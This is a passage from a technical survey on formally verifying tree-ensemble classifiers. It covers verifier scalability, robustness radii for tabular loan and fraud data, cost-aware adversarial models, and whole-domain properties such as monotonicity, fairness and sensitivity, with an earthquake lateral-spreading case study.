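For single queries on ordinary classifiers, the size of ensemble a tree verifier can handle depends on the method and the number of features. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani found their verifier VoTE practical for up to 25 trees of depth up to 20, provided the data had few features. With many features, leaves can combine in more ways, and VoTE reached its limits sooner. *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2019) extended VoTE to check coarse groups of leaf combinations first and examine the combinations within a group only where necessary. This version handled up to 50 trees of depth 10 on data with many features.

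Methods that compute bounds can scale further. MERGE averaged 12.6 seconds per image on a 200-tree digit model. Chen and colleagues report a verified accuracy of 78% for that model.

*On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, the 2025 study that found verification times from 0.1 to 1,000 seconds, shows most clearly how an exact method slows down. It covers six datasets, including German credit records, census income data and two large collections on fraud and malware. For each dataset, the experimenters chose a distance $\epsilon$ at which attacks would succeed on about 10% of the examples that an ordinary random forest classifies correctly. They then varied the forest from 5 to 125 trees and from depth 3 to 9, and solved Kantchelian and colleagues' MILP with SCIP, an open-source solver, on a single processor core.

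Verification time rose steeply with both the number of trees and their depth. Using a tenth of the trees made the search for $\epsilon$ between 10 and more than 1,000 times faster. Linear growth in the number of trees would give a tenfold speedup, and cubic growth would give a thousandfold one. The study describes the growth as exponential or a large polynomial. A developer who doubles the size of a forest for a small gain in accuracy may therefore no longer be able to verify it exactly.

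A second experiment compared eight ways of training ensembles, each with its own tuned settings. On any one dataset, the slowest models took about 100 times as long to verify as the fastest. Ordinary random forests took about ten times as long as ordinary boosted trees, but this ratio may also reflect differences in model size, and neither type was consistently faster to verify in the policy benchmarks. For six blocks without costs, the Veritas-based method took 58 seconds on the boosted ensemble and 19 on the forest, although the forest had fewer trees.

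The models that were fastest to verify were also less robust. On the fraud data, ordinary boosted trees had 76% accuracy, but only 3% of examples withstood every change within $\epsilon$. Models trained with Groot, a method for training robust forests, had 77% accuracy and 76% robustness but took roughly ten times as long to verify. Part of this difference in time may arise because the solver can stop when it finds a counterexample, and the boosted model had one near almost every example.

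Robust Boost, a boosting method that uses exact or bounded robustness during training, is a partial exception to this pattern. It reached 78% on both measures and was often faster to verify than the forests, by up to a factor of ten. But training it on the fraud data took 47 minutes, compared with under three seconds for Groot. Verifying Groot's forests took 10 to 100 times as long as training them. This verification time matters most to a developer who tries many settings and verifies each resulting model.

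### What shared benchmarks change

Neural network verifiers compete every year in VNN-COMP. The organisers supply networks and properties in standard file formats (ONNX and VNN-LIB, respectively), run the tools on rented machines of equal cost, and penalise wrong answers heavily. These rules make the ranking of tools fairly trustworthy. The share of instances solved is harder to interpret, because participants can propose benchmarks, and a good contest needs problems that are neither too easy nor hopeless for every tool. A high share therefore doesn't mean that verifiers can handle most networks in use.

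Tree ensembles appear to have no comparable competition. The main obstacle is the lack of an agreed set of ensembles and properties with fixed time limits and hardware, not the file format, since ONNX can describe trees too. Researchers instead choose their own models and run competing tools themselves. Even a careful comparison, such as the 2021 one of Veritas with MERGE and MILP, may favor the new tool, because its developers know best how to tune it.

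The policy benchmarks show the value of sharing models. Jain and colleagues' tree policies were available in Veritas's file format, so Schubert and Höller could run both methods on identical ensembles. They found cases where the earlier method was hundreds of times slower than necessary. Without such reuse, a claim that one verifier is ten times faster than another applies only to the models tested.

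### Handwritten digits at the same distance

MNIST is one of the few datasets on which researchers have verified both kinds of model, but often for different sizes of pixel change. The 200-tree ensemble's verified accuracy of 78% is for changes of up to 0.2 per pixel under the L-infinity norm. β-CROWN proved 72.7% for a small convolutional network under the same norm, but for changes of only up to 0.12. A proof that covers changes of up to 0.2 also covers those up to 0.12, so the ensemble's verified accuracy at 0.12 is at least 78%, higher than the network's.

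This doesn't show that the tree verifier is better. β-CROWN came within half a percentage point of the upper limit set by attacks, so the network itself kept the figure low. The ensemble, unlike the network, was trained for robustness.

The multi-class problem that Devos and colleagues identified applies only to targeted questions, so it doesn't affect these figures. Comparing the verifiers would require the gap between proofs and successful attacks for both models, measured at the same distance and with the same time per image.

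## What a robustness radius means for tabular data

On the images of handwritten digits, a change of 0.2 in any pixel is a fifth of the range from black to white. A norm ball suits such data because all features share one unit. The features in loan data don't. Suppose a bank's record of a refused applicant lists an income of 45,000 euros, an age of 40, two late payments and the region North. An L-infinity ball of radius 1 lets the income change by up to one euro, the age by up to one year and the number of late payments by up to one, but the norm doesn't define a distance between North and South.

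A small ball around an image is meant to contain only images that a person couldn't tell apart from the original. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2022), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, doubt that this idea carries over to tabular data. Their example is a fraud detector that uses a transaction's amount and the device that sent it. It is unclear whether switching from an Android phone to an iPhone is a noticeable change, and a fraudster who can get $2,000 past the detector instead of $200 has no reason to care whether the change is noticeable.

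### The choice of scale

Analysts usually rescale each feature to run from 0 to 1 before they measure distances. Suppose incomes range from 10,000 to 1,000,000 euros and the ensemble would approve the applicant if they earned at least 50,000. The distance from the applicant's income to that threshold depends on whether the analyst rescales the income itself or its logarithm.

| Scaling | Income of 45,000 | Split at 50,000 | Distance |
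|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 0.0354 | 0.0404 | 0.005 |
| Logarithmic | 0.3266 | 0.3495 | 0.023 |

A split only compares an income with a threshold, and both scalings keep incomes in the same order. If the bank converts the thresholds along with the data, every applicant reaches the same leaves as before. All the decisions stay the same, yet the distance more than quadruples. (Retraining on logarithms can move a threshold slightly, because many programs place it halfway between two training values.)

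The choice of scaling can also change which counterexample is nearest. Suppose the ensemble would also approve this applicant at age 41, and ages range from 18 to 90. One year is then a distance of 0.014. The nearest approval requires a higher income under linear scaling, but only one more year of age under logarithmic scaling. Linear distances also depend on outliers. If the richest person in the data earned 200,000 euros instead of a million, the linear distance to the income split would be 0.026, about five times as large.

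Published radii are therefore weak evidence of which of two models is more robust if the models use different data. In the 2021 Veritas experiment, Devos and colleagues rescaled four datasets to the range 0 to 1 but left the three image datasets in pixel intensities, so the average exact radius of 0.00183 on the particle-physics data can't be compared with the 10.4 on the full set of digits. The experiment's comparison of verifiers is unaffected because it divides each lower bound by the exact radius on the same data.

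The bank can avoid the problem by giving each feature its own margin in its original unit, such as 2,000 euros of income, one late payment and no change in age. These margins still define a box, so a tree verifier can handle it as easily as a norm ball, and the box contains the same applicants under either scaling.

### Categories

Region has no natural order, so analysts often use one-hot encoding, which replaces it with one yes-or-no feature per region, exactly one of which equals 1. Trees can split these features at 0.5. Suppose there are four regions, a row's region is North, and $\epsilon$ is below 0.5. Within the ball, the North feature stays above 0.5 and the other three stay below it, so the trees treat every point as North. A proof for this ball is valid, but it doesn't cover any change of region, even though the region features were allowed to vary.

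With an $\epsilon$ above 0.5, each of the four features can flip independently. Only four of the 16 resulting combinations describe a real applicant, since one has no region and eleven have two or more. If one tree adds points for North and another adds points for South, the ensemble might approve an applicant marked as living in both. The verifier would report this as a counterexample, and the radius would be too small. A ball this large also lets every rescaled number move by half its range.

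The fix is a one-of-$k$ constraint that requires exactly one of the $k$ features to equal 1. Devos and colleagues needed it for a soccer model, where each action has a single type, such as a pass or a shot. During its search, Veritas can discard any list of leaves that requires two "yes" values or a "no" for every category. In a MILP, the same constraint is a single equation.

Each check is quick, but checking pairs of leaves, which is enough for boxes alone, no longer shows that one input can reach them all. Suppose there are only three regions, and leaves from three different trees require "not North", "not South" and "not East". Any two of these leaves are compatible, because one region remains, but no applicant can reach all three. The estimate in Veritas can also add up leaf values from the remaining trees that need different regions, which loosens its upper bound.

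Alternatively, the bank can run a separate query for each region, so that each query covers an ordinary box. Four regions take four queries, but adding an occupation feature with twelve categories raises the number to 48.

### Whole numbers, fixed features and blanks

If late payments range from 0 to 20, an $\epsilon$ of 0.03 allows a change of 0.6. The applicant's two late payments can then become 2.6, which crosses a split at 2.5, and the verifier reports a counterexample that can't exist. Rounding the ends of the interval inward to whole numbers prevents this, and the region remains a box.

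If a feature can't change, the verifier can hold it at its current value. *TabularBench* (Simonetto, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) holds 19 features fixed in a set of Lending Club loan records because the lender controls those features. Other features can change in only one direction. The number of past late payments can rise but not fall, so its interval should start at the current value.

Missing values are harder to fit into a norm. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025) mentions loan applications in which the field for previous loans is blank. No norm gives the distance between a blank and "two previous loans". Some programs fill the blank with a typical value, but a ball around that value is then centred on a guess rather than a measurement. XGBoost instead learns which branch a blank should take at each split.

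For a blank field, a more useful query lets that feature take any value in its range and holds the other features fixed. If the verifier proves that the decision is the same for all these values, and the model also gives that decision for the blank, the missing information did not affect the decision.

### Features that depend on each other

An applicant aged 20 who has worked since 17 has three years of employment. A ball in which both numbers can change by up to two includes an 18-year-old with five years of employment, who would have started work at 13. If nobody can work before 16, years employed can't exceed age minus 16. The boundary of this condition is a slanted line in the plane of the two features, so no box can express it.

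A tree verifier can check one such condition by comparing the lowest number of years in a box with the highest age. When several conditions share features, the verifier may need to solve a linear program for each box, which using boxes normally makes unnecessary.

Real datasets can have many of these conditions. The botnet-detection data in *TabularBench* have 756 features and 360 linear constraints. The credit data have only about ten constraints, but most are non-linear. One constraint in the phishing data is that a web address can't be shorter than the hostname it contains.

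Simonetto and colleagues tested five types of neural network with a combination of gradient-based and genetic attacks, which could change an input by up to 0.5 in L2 distance. An attack counted as successful only if the changed record satisfied all the constraints. The table shows percentage accuracy on the credit data with and without adversarial training, which adds attacked examples to the training data.

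| Network | Ordinary training | Under attack | Adversarial training | Under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 69.5 | 7.9 | 73.9 | 70.3 |
| RLN | 68.3 | 0.0 | 69.5 | 63.0 |
| VIME | 67.0 | 2.4 | 65.5 | 10.4 |
| STG | 66.4 | 53.6 | 15.6 | 12.1 |
| TabNet | 67.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

After ordinary training, the five networks' test accuracies are within about three points of each other, but their accuracies under attack range from zero to 53.6%. The figures under attack are upper limits on true robustness. The benchmark includes no tree ensembles, so it doesn't show whether they would do better.

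Simonetto and colleagues found that attacks that ignore the constraints make models look more robust than they are, probably because part of the search goes to invalid records. A verifier that ignores the constraints makes models look less robust, because it checks too large a region. Its proofs remain valid, but its counterexamples may be impossible records.

### Budgets and costs

Under the standard definition, which Calzavara's group uses, an attacker has one distance budget for all features together. The L0 norm, which counts how many features change, doesn't depend on scaling, but a single change could take the applicant's income from 45,000 to a million. It also counts a move from North to South as two changes in one-hot data, so a budget of one admits only impossible regions. The L1 norm adds up the changes, so many small ones count for more than a single small one, but it depends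 on scaling again. (The norm also affects how hard exact verification is.)

He et al. judge attacks on tabular data by how close the changed record is to the original, how many features differ, and how well the changed record fits the data distribution. They also describe LowProFool, an attack that weights each feature's change by the feature's correlation with the outcome, on the assumption that people are less likely to notice changes to weakly correlated features. Simonetto et al. point out that nobody has tested such measures against human judgement, and they use L2 distance because they see no clear reason to prefer another.

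A more practical approach is to ask how hard each change is to make. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications*, did this for spam links on Twitter. (This is a different group from the one behind MERGE.) They labelled the cost of raising and lowering each of 25 features as negligible, low, medium or high. Spammers can easily reduce the number of servers behind a malicious page, for instance, but adding servers means renting more hosting that tolerates abuse. For each feature $x_j$, the allowed range is

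$$[x_j - l_j,\ x_j + h_j],$$

where $l_j$ and $h_j$ are smaller for more expensive changes. The region is still a box, but it need not be symmetric.

They trained boosted ensembles against 19 versions of these ranges and compared them with models from an older method that assumes an L-infinity ball. An exact MILP attack then found the minimum-cost evasion of each model. The table shows one of their cost measures, the sum of the rescaled changes, weighted 1 for negligible, 2 for low, and 3 for medium and high costs.

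| Training | Accuracy | False positives | Average evasion cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.38% | 0.89% | 0.009 |
| L-infinity, $\epsilon = 0.03$ | 96.59% | 5.49% | 0.070 |
| L-infinity, $\epsilon = 0.05$ | 94.51% | 7.27% | 0.109 |
| Best cost-aware model for this measure | 97.82% | 2.65% | 0.090 |

The cost-aware model beats the first L-infinity model on all three measures. The second L-infinity model is more expensive to evade than the cost-aware model but wrongly flags many more harmless links.

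The cost ranges may not explain all of the improvement, because the two methods also use different training algorithms. On other data, with an L-infinity ball for both, the new algorithm increased the evasion distance of boosted models by an average factor of 1.25, about the same as the increase from 0.070 to 0.090. The ranges also need careful tuning. Only five of the 19 cost-aware models were harder to evade than the first L-infinity model, even when measured by the costs they were trained for.

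Separate ranges still let an attacker change every feature at once at no extra cost. Kireev and colleagues object to this and add up the costs instead. They use records of about 300,000 home-loan applicants and assume that an attacker can change 28 of the 33 features. Some of their assumed prices are:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Email details, or day and hour of the application | $0.10 |
| Income | $1 per extra dollar |
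| Phone details | $10 |
| Documents, such as car ownership | $100 |
| Education or family status | $1,000 |
| Halving the gap to a perfect credit score | $10,000 |

The last row models credit piggybacking, in which someone with a good credit history shares an account for a fee. Raising a score from 0.5 to 0.75 costs $10,000, and so does raising it from 0.9 to 0.95, although the first change is five times as large when measured by a norm.

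Suppose a refused applicant could get a loan by raising their income by $5,000 or by changing one document for $100. The cheapest successful change costs $100, however the analyst scales the data. Kireev and colleagues define the attacker's utility as the gain minus the cost, and this determines whether the change is worth making. They set the gain equal to the loan, in effect assuming that the attacker never repays it. An attacker who wants a profit of at least $10,000 from a $12,000 loan can spend up to $2,000, so only the document change is worthwhile.

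The prices are rough guesses, but if the bank sets them too low, a proof that the model is safe also covers attackers who face higher prices. The bank can't just drop every feature that applicants could manipulate. When Kireev and colleagues blanked out all 28, accuracy on the home-loan data fell from 68% to 55.6%, not far above the 50.1% of random guessing.

One attack repeatedly makes the change that raises the model's score most per dollar. On a set of card transactions, the median attack cost the same as the true minimum, but the average cost was 1.8 times the minimum and a few attacks cost over 100 times as much. So even when this attack finds only an expensive way to evade the model, a cheaper one may exist.

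For tree ensembles, a MILP solver can find the true minimum, even when costs are non-linear. The output can change only where a feature crosses a threshold, so the program needs only the cost of reaching each interval between thresholds. Even the credit-score formula becomes a short list of constants. The solver may still take a long time, as it does for ordinary distances.

### What neural networks share

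Most of these problems come from the data, so neural networks have them too. Scaling affects a network's radius as it does an ensemble's, but it also affects how well the network trains, which gives the analyst some reason to prefer one scaling over another. Scaling barely changes a tree ensemble's predictions, so they offer almost no guidance on which to choose.

One-hot features cause more trouble for networks than for tree ensembles. A ball with $\epsilon = 0.1$ contains inputs that are nine-tenths North and one-tenth South, and a network's output can change at these inputs. An impossible applicant can therefore limit the network's radius at distances where a tree ensemble's output wouldn't change. Whole-number features cause the same problem, because a network's output can differ between 2 and 2.3 late payments. Non-linear costs are also harder to handle exactly for networks, since the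 output can change between any two values.

Linear conditions such as the one on age and years employed favour networks, whose verifiers can take them directly, as in the planning problems.

### When nobody is attacking

A small radius doesn't by itself mean that a loan model is wrong. Slightly changing a few pixels can't turn an image of a 2 into a 6, so a changed prediction is an error, but an extra 5,000 euros of income may really make an applicant more likely to repay, so a changed decision can be correct. Any model that approves some applicants and refuses others has a decision boundary, and applicants near it will have a small radius. Most applicants aren't attackers, and for someone who was refused, a small radius may even be good news, because a modest and honest change would be enough to get the loan.

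Small changes still matter, because records contain errors and people's circumstances shift. A clerk may enter a late payment twice, or an applicant may have a birthday between two visits to the bank. Suppose recorded incomes can be up to 2% too low. The applicant with a recorded income of 45,000 euros then earns at most about 46,000, well below the split at 50,000. But someone with a recorded income of 49,500 could earn just over 50,000, so the refusal may result from a recording error. The bank could send such cases to a loan officer. It can then set the margin for each feature by measuring how accurate its records are.

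However, honest errors rarely all point in the worst direction. If each of five features independently has a one-in-ten chance of being wrong by its full margin in the harmful direction, all five are wrong together only once in 100,000 cases. A proof that covers the whole box shows that the prediction stays the same even then. If the verifier finds a counterexample instead, the bank still needs to know how likely such errors are, and sampling realistic errors is a better way to estimate that than measuring a radius.

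## Properties that must hold for every input

A bank may want to assure a regulator that a higher income never lowers anyone's score, or that a customer's sex never decides a loan. To prove either claim, the verifier has to search the whole input domain, because robustness proofs for past applicants cover only inputs close to theirs.

### Why the whole domain is harder

In the earlier example of 100 trees with 64 leaves each, suppose a small ball around one applicant reaches only two leaves per tree. The verifier can discard the other leaves before it starts, so at most $2^{100}$ combinations remain (about $10^{30}$). For a query about the whole domain, it can't discard any leaves and starts with up to $64^{100}$ combinations (more than $10^{180}$). A good search visits few of these combinations in either case, but its first bound is looser for the whole-domain query because it adds up the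 best leaf of every tree, wherever in the domain those leaves lie.

Monotonicity and fairness also compare two inputs, neither of which is known in advance. A MILP or SMT encoding therefore needs two copies of its variables, and Veritas must build two lists of leaves. Varshney, Gupta and colleagues (2026) point out in *Data-Aware and Scalable Sensitivity Analysis for Decision Tree Ensembles* that many shortcuts in local robustness verifiers depend on knowing one of the inputs.

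### The properties as formulas

Let $f(x)$ be the model's score, with a positive score meaning "yes". The model is monotone in feature $i$ if, for all inputs $x$ and $x'$,

$$x_i \le x'_i \ \text{ and } \ x_j = x'_j \text{ for all } j \neq i \quad \Rightarrow \quad f(x) \le f(x').$$

A threshold rule fixes the decision in some region $Q$, for example by refusing everyone with more than ten late payments. It involves only one input:

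$$x \in Q \quad \Rightarrow \quad f(x) \le 0.$$

A model is sensitive to a set $S$ of features if changing only those features can flip the decision. Formally, there are two inputs with

$$x_j = x'_j \text{ for all } j \notin S, \qquad f(x) \ge \delta, \qquad f(x') \le -\delta.$$

A larger $\delta$ restricts the search to pairs where the model is confident on both inputs. To prove that the model is not sensitive, the verifier must show that no such pair exists.

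Individual fairness means that similar people get similar outcomes. If $S$ contains protected features such as sex and race, two people are similar in the strictest sense when they agree on every other feature, and fairness then means that the model is not sensitive to $S$. A broader definition also lets each of the other features differ by a small margin.

Global robustness extends local robustness to the whole domain:

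$$\|x - x'\| \le \epsilon \quad \Rightarrow \quad x \text{ and } x' \text{ get the same class}.$$

No useful classifier on continuous features can satisfy this property, because two applicants on opposite sides of its decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together. The broader version of individual fairness has the same problem. Researchers therefore often require the property only when the model's confidence in its prediction for $x$ exceeds some level $\kappa$.

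### Four rules for earthquake damage

Global queries about a single input can be quick when there are few features. Kumar (2026), in *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading*, verified models that predict where an earthquake will cause lateral spreading, in which shaking makes wet soil behave like a liquid and slide sideways towards a free face, such as a river bank. The data cover 7,291 sites from the 2011 Christchurch earthquake, 42% of which spread. Each site has four features: groundwater depth, distance to the nearest free face, slope, and peak ground acceleration (PGA), which measures the strength of shaking in units of gravity, $g$.

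Kumar wrote down four rules that a sensible model should obey.

| Rule | Requirement |
|---|---|
| A | Predict no spreading if groundwater is deeper than 5 m |
| B | Stronger shaking never lowers the score |
| C | Predict no spreading if the free face is over 2.5 km away and PGA is below 0.35 $g$ |
| D | Predict no spreading if, in addition, the slope is below 0.1% |

Any model that obeys C also obeys D, so D only shows whether a violation of C persists on flat ground.

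The main XGBoost model has 100 trees and 2,380 leaves. To check a rule, Kumar's program writes each tree in a model as a nested "if, then, else" expression and adds up the expressions. The SMT solver Z3 then searches for a violation. For rule A, a violation is a site with groundwater deeper than 5 m and a positive score.

A small example has two trees. When groundwater is at least 2.5 m deep, the first tree contributes −0.1 if PGA is below 0.42 $g$ and 0.05 otherwise. The second contributes 0.2 within 1 km of a free face and −0.3 further away. The solver can ignore the first tree's branch for shallower groundwater and finds that 0.05 and 0.2 can occur together. A site with groundwater at 5.5 m, a free face 0.5 km away and a PGA of 0.45 $g$ is a counterexample to rule A.

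Kumar trained two kinds of model. The second, an explainable boosting machine (EBM), adds up step functions that each depend on one or two features.

| Model | Accuracy | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost, unconstrained | 82.5% | broken | broken | broken | broken |
| XGBoost, monotone in depth, distance and PGA | 69.3% | broken | proved | broken | broken |
| EBM, unconstrained | 80.1% | broken | broken | broken | broken |
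| EBM, monotone in PGA | 70.5% | broken | proved | broken | broken |
| EBM, monotone in all four features | 67.2% | broken | proved | proved | proved |

For the unconstrained XGBoost model, Z3 found a counterexample to each rule within a second. EBMs are supposed to be easier to interpret, but their encoding is much larger, and finding a violation of rule C in the unconstrained EBM took 22 minutes. All the proofs cover only the ranges in the data, so they don't apply to an earthquake with a PGA above 0.57 $g$.

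Kumar also tested rule C on a grid with 200 values per feature. The program evaluated 1.6 billion inputs in 184 seconds and found no violation, while Z3 found one in 0.19 seconds. The XGBoost model breaks the rule only at distances from 2.500 to 2.505 km, and the nearest grid points were at about 2.496 and 2.513 km.

This shows why testing can't prove a rule, but the violation itself hardly matters, because it is only five metres wide and raising the rule's threshold to 2.51 km would apparently remove it. The violations of rule A are more serious. The model broke this rule at every threshold Kumar tried from 3 to 6 m, and gave a site with groundwater at 5.65 m a 91% probability of spreading. The solver returns "violated" in both cases, so the developer still has to find out how far each violation extends.

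An engineer who inspected that prediction with SHAP, a popular tool that divides credit for a prediction among the input features, might not have noticed anything wrong. SHAP attributed the prediction mainly to the nearby free face, the strong shaking and the slope, and ranked groundwater depth last.

### The price of obeying the rules

Kumar trained 33 variants, and none both exceeds 80% accuracy and satisfies all four rules. Most variants were checked only for rule B, on 120 sampled series of inputs with increasing PGA. These checks are enough to support the negative result because a single violation shows that a model breaks the rule. The result doesn't show that satisfying the rules must reduce accuracy by 10 to 15 points.

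A model that always predicts "no spreading" obeys all four rules and classifies 58% of the sites correctly. The most constrained EBM is only nine percentage points more accurate. Enforcing rule B, monotonicity in PGA, lowered the EBM's accuracy from 80.1% to 70.5%, and constraining the other three features lowered it by another 3.3 points.

Kumar attributes the violations to regions with little data. That fits the counterexamples to rule C, but a region with few sites can't explain a loss of almost ten points on the test set. More likely, the data show less spreading at some higher levels of shaking, perhaps because PGA in a single earthquake also reflects a site's location. If so, a model that satisfies rule B might do worse on this test set but better in the next earthquake, though test data from the same earthquake can't show whether it would.

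### What monotone constraints can express

XGBoost can enforce monotonicity during training. If the bank requires scores to rise with income, XGBoost rejects any split on income that would give the higher-income side a lower value. It also limits later splits on both sides so that they can't reverse the order. Every tree is then monotone in income, so their sum is too.

The same reasoning speeds up verification. Kumar proved rule B for the constrained XGBoost model in two ways. Comparing two inputs across the whole ensemble took 480 seconds, while checking the 100 trees one at a time took 0.6 seconds in total. Checking each tree separately may not work for a model trained without constraints. If one tree drops by 1 at an income of 50 and another rises by 2 at the same income, their sum is monotone even though the first tree isn't, so a single tree failing the check doesn't prove that the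 ensemble isn't monotone.

A monotone constraint controls the direction of a feature's effect, but not the level of the score. The constrained XGBoost model still predicts spreading at a site with groundwater at 5.014 m, because the site is only 11 m from a free face. The score falls with groundwater depth, as required, but stays above zero. Even the EBM with all four constraints breaks rule A, though only at one site, where it gives a probability of 50.3%. Monotone constraints also can't enforce rule C, because it fixes the decision for a combination of distance and shaking.

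Monotonicity makes threshold rules much easier to check. Suppose the score never rises as groundwater depth or distance to a free face increases, and never falls as slope or PGA increases. Among all sites with groundwater deeper than 5 m, the highest score must occur where the depth is just over 5 m, right next to a free face, on the steepest slope and under the strongest shaking. If the model predicts no spreading there, rule A holds everywhere, so one evaluation replaces the search. This works for any monotone model, including a neural network.

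A developer can also enforce threshold rules without retraining, by capping the score at zero wherever the conditions of rule A or C hold. Kumar mentions such clamping as a possible extension. Clamping the EBM that is monotone in PGA would produce a model that obeys all four rules. It wouldn't break rule B, because the cap applies either at every level of shaking or only at the weakest levels. Only four training sites meet the conditions of rule C, and none of them spread, so enforcing that rule should barely reduce accuracy. The difficult trade-off in this study is between accuracy and monotonicity.

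### When one feature can flip the decision

Sensitivity is hard to verify even for a single feature. Ahmad, Tayal and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Sensitivity Verification for Additive Decision Tree Ensembles* by adapting the 3-SAT construction from the section on complexity. They add a clause containing only a new variable $v$, so the output is always "no" if $v$ is false. Changing $v$ can therefore flip the output only if some assignment satisfies all the original clauses, so a fast test for sensitivity to $v$ would also solve 3-SAT quickly.

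Their trees have depth 3, but Varshney and colleagues show that the problem is NP-hard even for stumps, which have only one split. They start from the subset-sum problem, which asks whether some of a set of integers add up to a target. Suppose the integers are 3, 5 and 8 and the target is 11. Each of three stumps either adds its integer to the score or leaves the score unchanged. A fourth stump, which splits on the sensitive feature, adds either −11.5 or −10.5. Changing the sensitive feature flips the score's sign only if the other stumps add up to exactly 11, as 3 and 8 do.

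Stumps are easy to verify for local robustness under the L-infinity norm because a verifier can take the worst value of each feature separately. This doesn't work here because the two inputs must share the values of all other features, and a value that raises one input's score also raises the other's.

Ahmad and colleagues built SensPB, a tool that uses pseudo-Boolean constraints, each of which compares a weighted sum of 0/1 variables with a number. SensPB multiplies the leaf values by a precision factor and rounds them to whole numbers, always in the direction that makes a counterexample easier to find. If it finds none, the model is provably not sensitive. If it finds a pair of inputs that form a counterexample, their true scores may fall short of the required $\delta$, by up to about 0.1 in the experiments. The required scores in those experiments were about +0.62 and −0.62, which correspond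 to probabilities of 65% and 35%.

They compared SensPB with Veritas, testing one sensitive feature at a time with a limit of one hour. The table shows average times.

| Model | Trees | SensPB, seconds | Veritas, seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 20 | 5.9 | 198 |
| Cod-rna | 80 | 8.3 | 346 |
| Two-digit MNIST | 50 | 14.9 | over 3,600 |
| Higgs | 100 | 1,188 | over 3,600 |

Veritas had the harder task, because it had to find the largest difference between two outputs, while SensPB needed only one pair of inputs on opposite sides of the boundary. But on the last two models, Veritas didn't find any valid pair in an hour. Its speed on local robustness evidently doesn't extend to questions about two unknown inputs.

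Varshney and colleagues' tool SViM uses two copies of the variables in Kantchelian and colleagues' MILP encoding, with two changes that make it faster. If the path to a leaf never tests a sensitive feature, either both inputs reach that leaf or neither does. SViM adds this as an explicit constraint, so only the remaining leaves can account for the difference between the two scores. It also makes this difference the objective to maximise, which guides the search towards a counterexample. Neither change affects which pairs count as counterexamples.

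SViM finished all 1,290 queries on two-class models, each within an hour. SensPB timed out on 205 of them, and the plain MILP encoding timed out on 153. SViM also finished all 538 queries on models with more than two classes. The plain MILP encoding timed out on 256 of those, and Veritas timed out on all but two.

The paper's abstract gives the scale as 800 trees of depth 8, but the listed benchmarks don't quite support this. The 800-tree models, trained on German credit data with 20 features, have an average depth of 4 or 5, and the two-class models of depth 8 have 60 trees. Even so, 800 trees is well within the range that banks might use and far more than the 30 in the policy experiments.

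The verifier from Calzavara's group instead derives logical conditions, readable by a human expert, under which a forest is guaranteed to treat people the same whatever their protected features. A bank could use these conditions to learn for which applicants its model is provably fair, even if it isn't fair for all. Ahmad and colleagues could not include this verifier in their comparison because it supports only random forests and they couldn't make it work with XGBoost models.

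All these proofs concern only the features the model receives. If the bank removes sex from the data, the model is trivially insensitive to it, but its outputs may still differ between men and women because of features such as occupation. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that their definition of fairness is only one of several competing ones.

### Counterexamples unlike any real case

A search over the whole domain can return inputs that will never occur in practice. Varshney and colleagues show two images of meaningless blobs that a digit classifier labels as 3 and 8. A bank could similarly object to a counterexample involving a 20-year-old with 30 years of employment.

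As with the impossible records in the previous section, this objection applies to counterexamples but not to proofs. When the verifier finds a strange counterexample, the developer may not know whether a realistic one also exists.

Varshney and colleagues offer two remedies. One changes the solver's objective so that it looks for the most plausible pair. The thresholds in the ensemble divide each feature into intervals, and the program calculates the share of the training data in each interval. It then maximises the product of these shares,

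$$\prod_j \pi_j(x_j)\,\pi_j(x'_j),$$

where $\pi_j(x_j)$ is the share of the data in the interval that contains $x_j$. In practice it maximises the sum of the logarithms, which a MILP solver can handle. But this treats the features as independent. If many people in the data are 20 years old and many others have worked for 30 years, the product can be high even though no one fits both descriptions.

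The other remedy handles such combinations by using an SMT solver to find boxes that contain no training data, such as "under 25 and employed for more than 15 years". The main search then avoids these boxes. In the experiments, each box restricted at most three features, and the program used up to 1,500 boxes per dataset.

| Method | Average distance from the data |
|---|---|
| No remedy | 0.57 |
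| Avoiding empty boxes | 0.31 |
| Maximising plausibility | 0.26 |
| Both | 0.17 |

The distances are in the L2 norm over the features that must stay the same. Using both remedies brought the counterexample closer to the data in about 86% of cases.

Maximising plausibility only changes which counterexample the solver returns, so if the solver finds none, the proof still covers the whole domain. Excluding empty boxes shrinks the domain, so the proof no longer covers an unusual applicant who falls into one of them. The bank could first run the query without exclusions and exclude the boxes only if the solver finds a counterexample.

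Whether an empty region matters depends on the property. A counterexample describing a person who can't exist is poor evidence of discrimination. But the earthquake rules exist partly to control predictions where data are scarce, since a future earthquake may produce conditions that the last one didn't. An attacker trying to evade a fraud detector may also choose inputs unlike any in the training data.

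### How much of the domain is affected

Naik and colleagues count sensitive regions with a tool called XCount, because a single counterexample doesn't show how common the problem is. The ensemble's thresholds divide the domain into a grid of cells. A cell is sensitive if changing only the chosen features can lead to another cell whose score differs by more than a set gap. In one of their examples, two features with two thresholds each make nine cells. With a gap of 80, only two of these cells are sensitive. They have scores of −15 and 70 and differ only in the chosen feature.

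Because the number of cells grows too quickly for exact counting, XCount splits the problem by the possible values of the sensitive features and estimates the size of the combined result by random sampling. In the experiments, its estimate was guaranteed to have at least a 90% probability of being within 10% of the true count. The 3,194 test queries used ensembles of 10 to 100 trees with depths from 3 to 6. XCount finished 1,552 of them within 30 minutes and 4 GB of memory, compared with 721 for the best general-purpose counting program. On ensembles with more than 400 thresholds, XCount finished fewer than half of the queries.

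Counting counterexamples is much harder than finding one, which SViM can do for an ensemble of 800 trees. The experiments let the sensitive feature cross only one threshold. That covers any change in a yes-or-no feature, but for age it covers only moves between neighbouring intervals.

Naik and colleagues suggest that a regulator could require a credit model to be sensitive on at most 1% of its input space. Counting cells is a poor way to measure that share. If an ensemble splits incomes at 50,000 and 50,100 euros, the narrow cell between them counts as much as a cell that covers all incomes above 100,000. One per cent of the cells may contain no applicants or half of them. Counts are more useful for comparing models on the same grid. When Naik and colleagues compared models this way on census income data, stronger regularisation (a training penalty that discourages complex trees) reduced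 the number of sensitive cells with little effect on accuracy.

### Glitches

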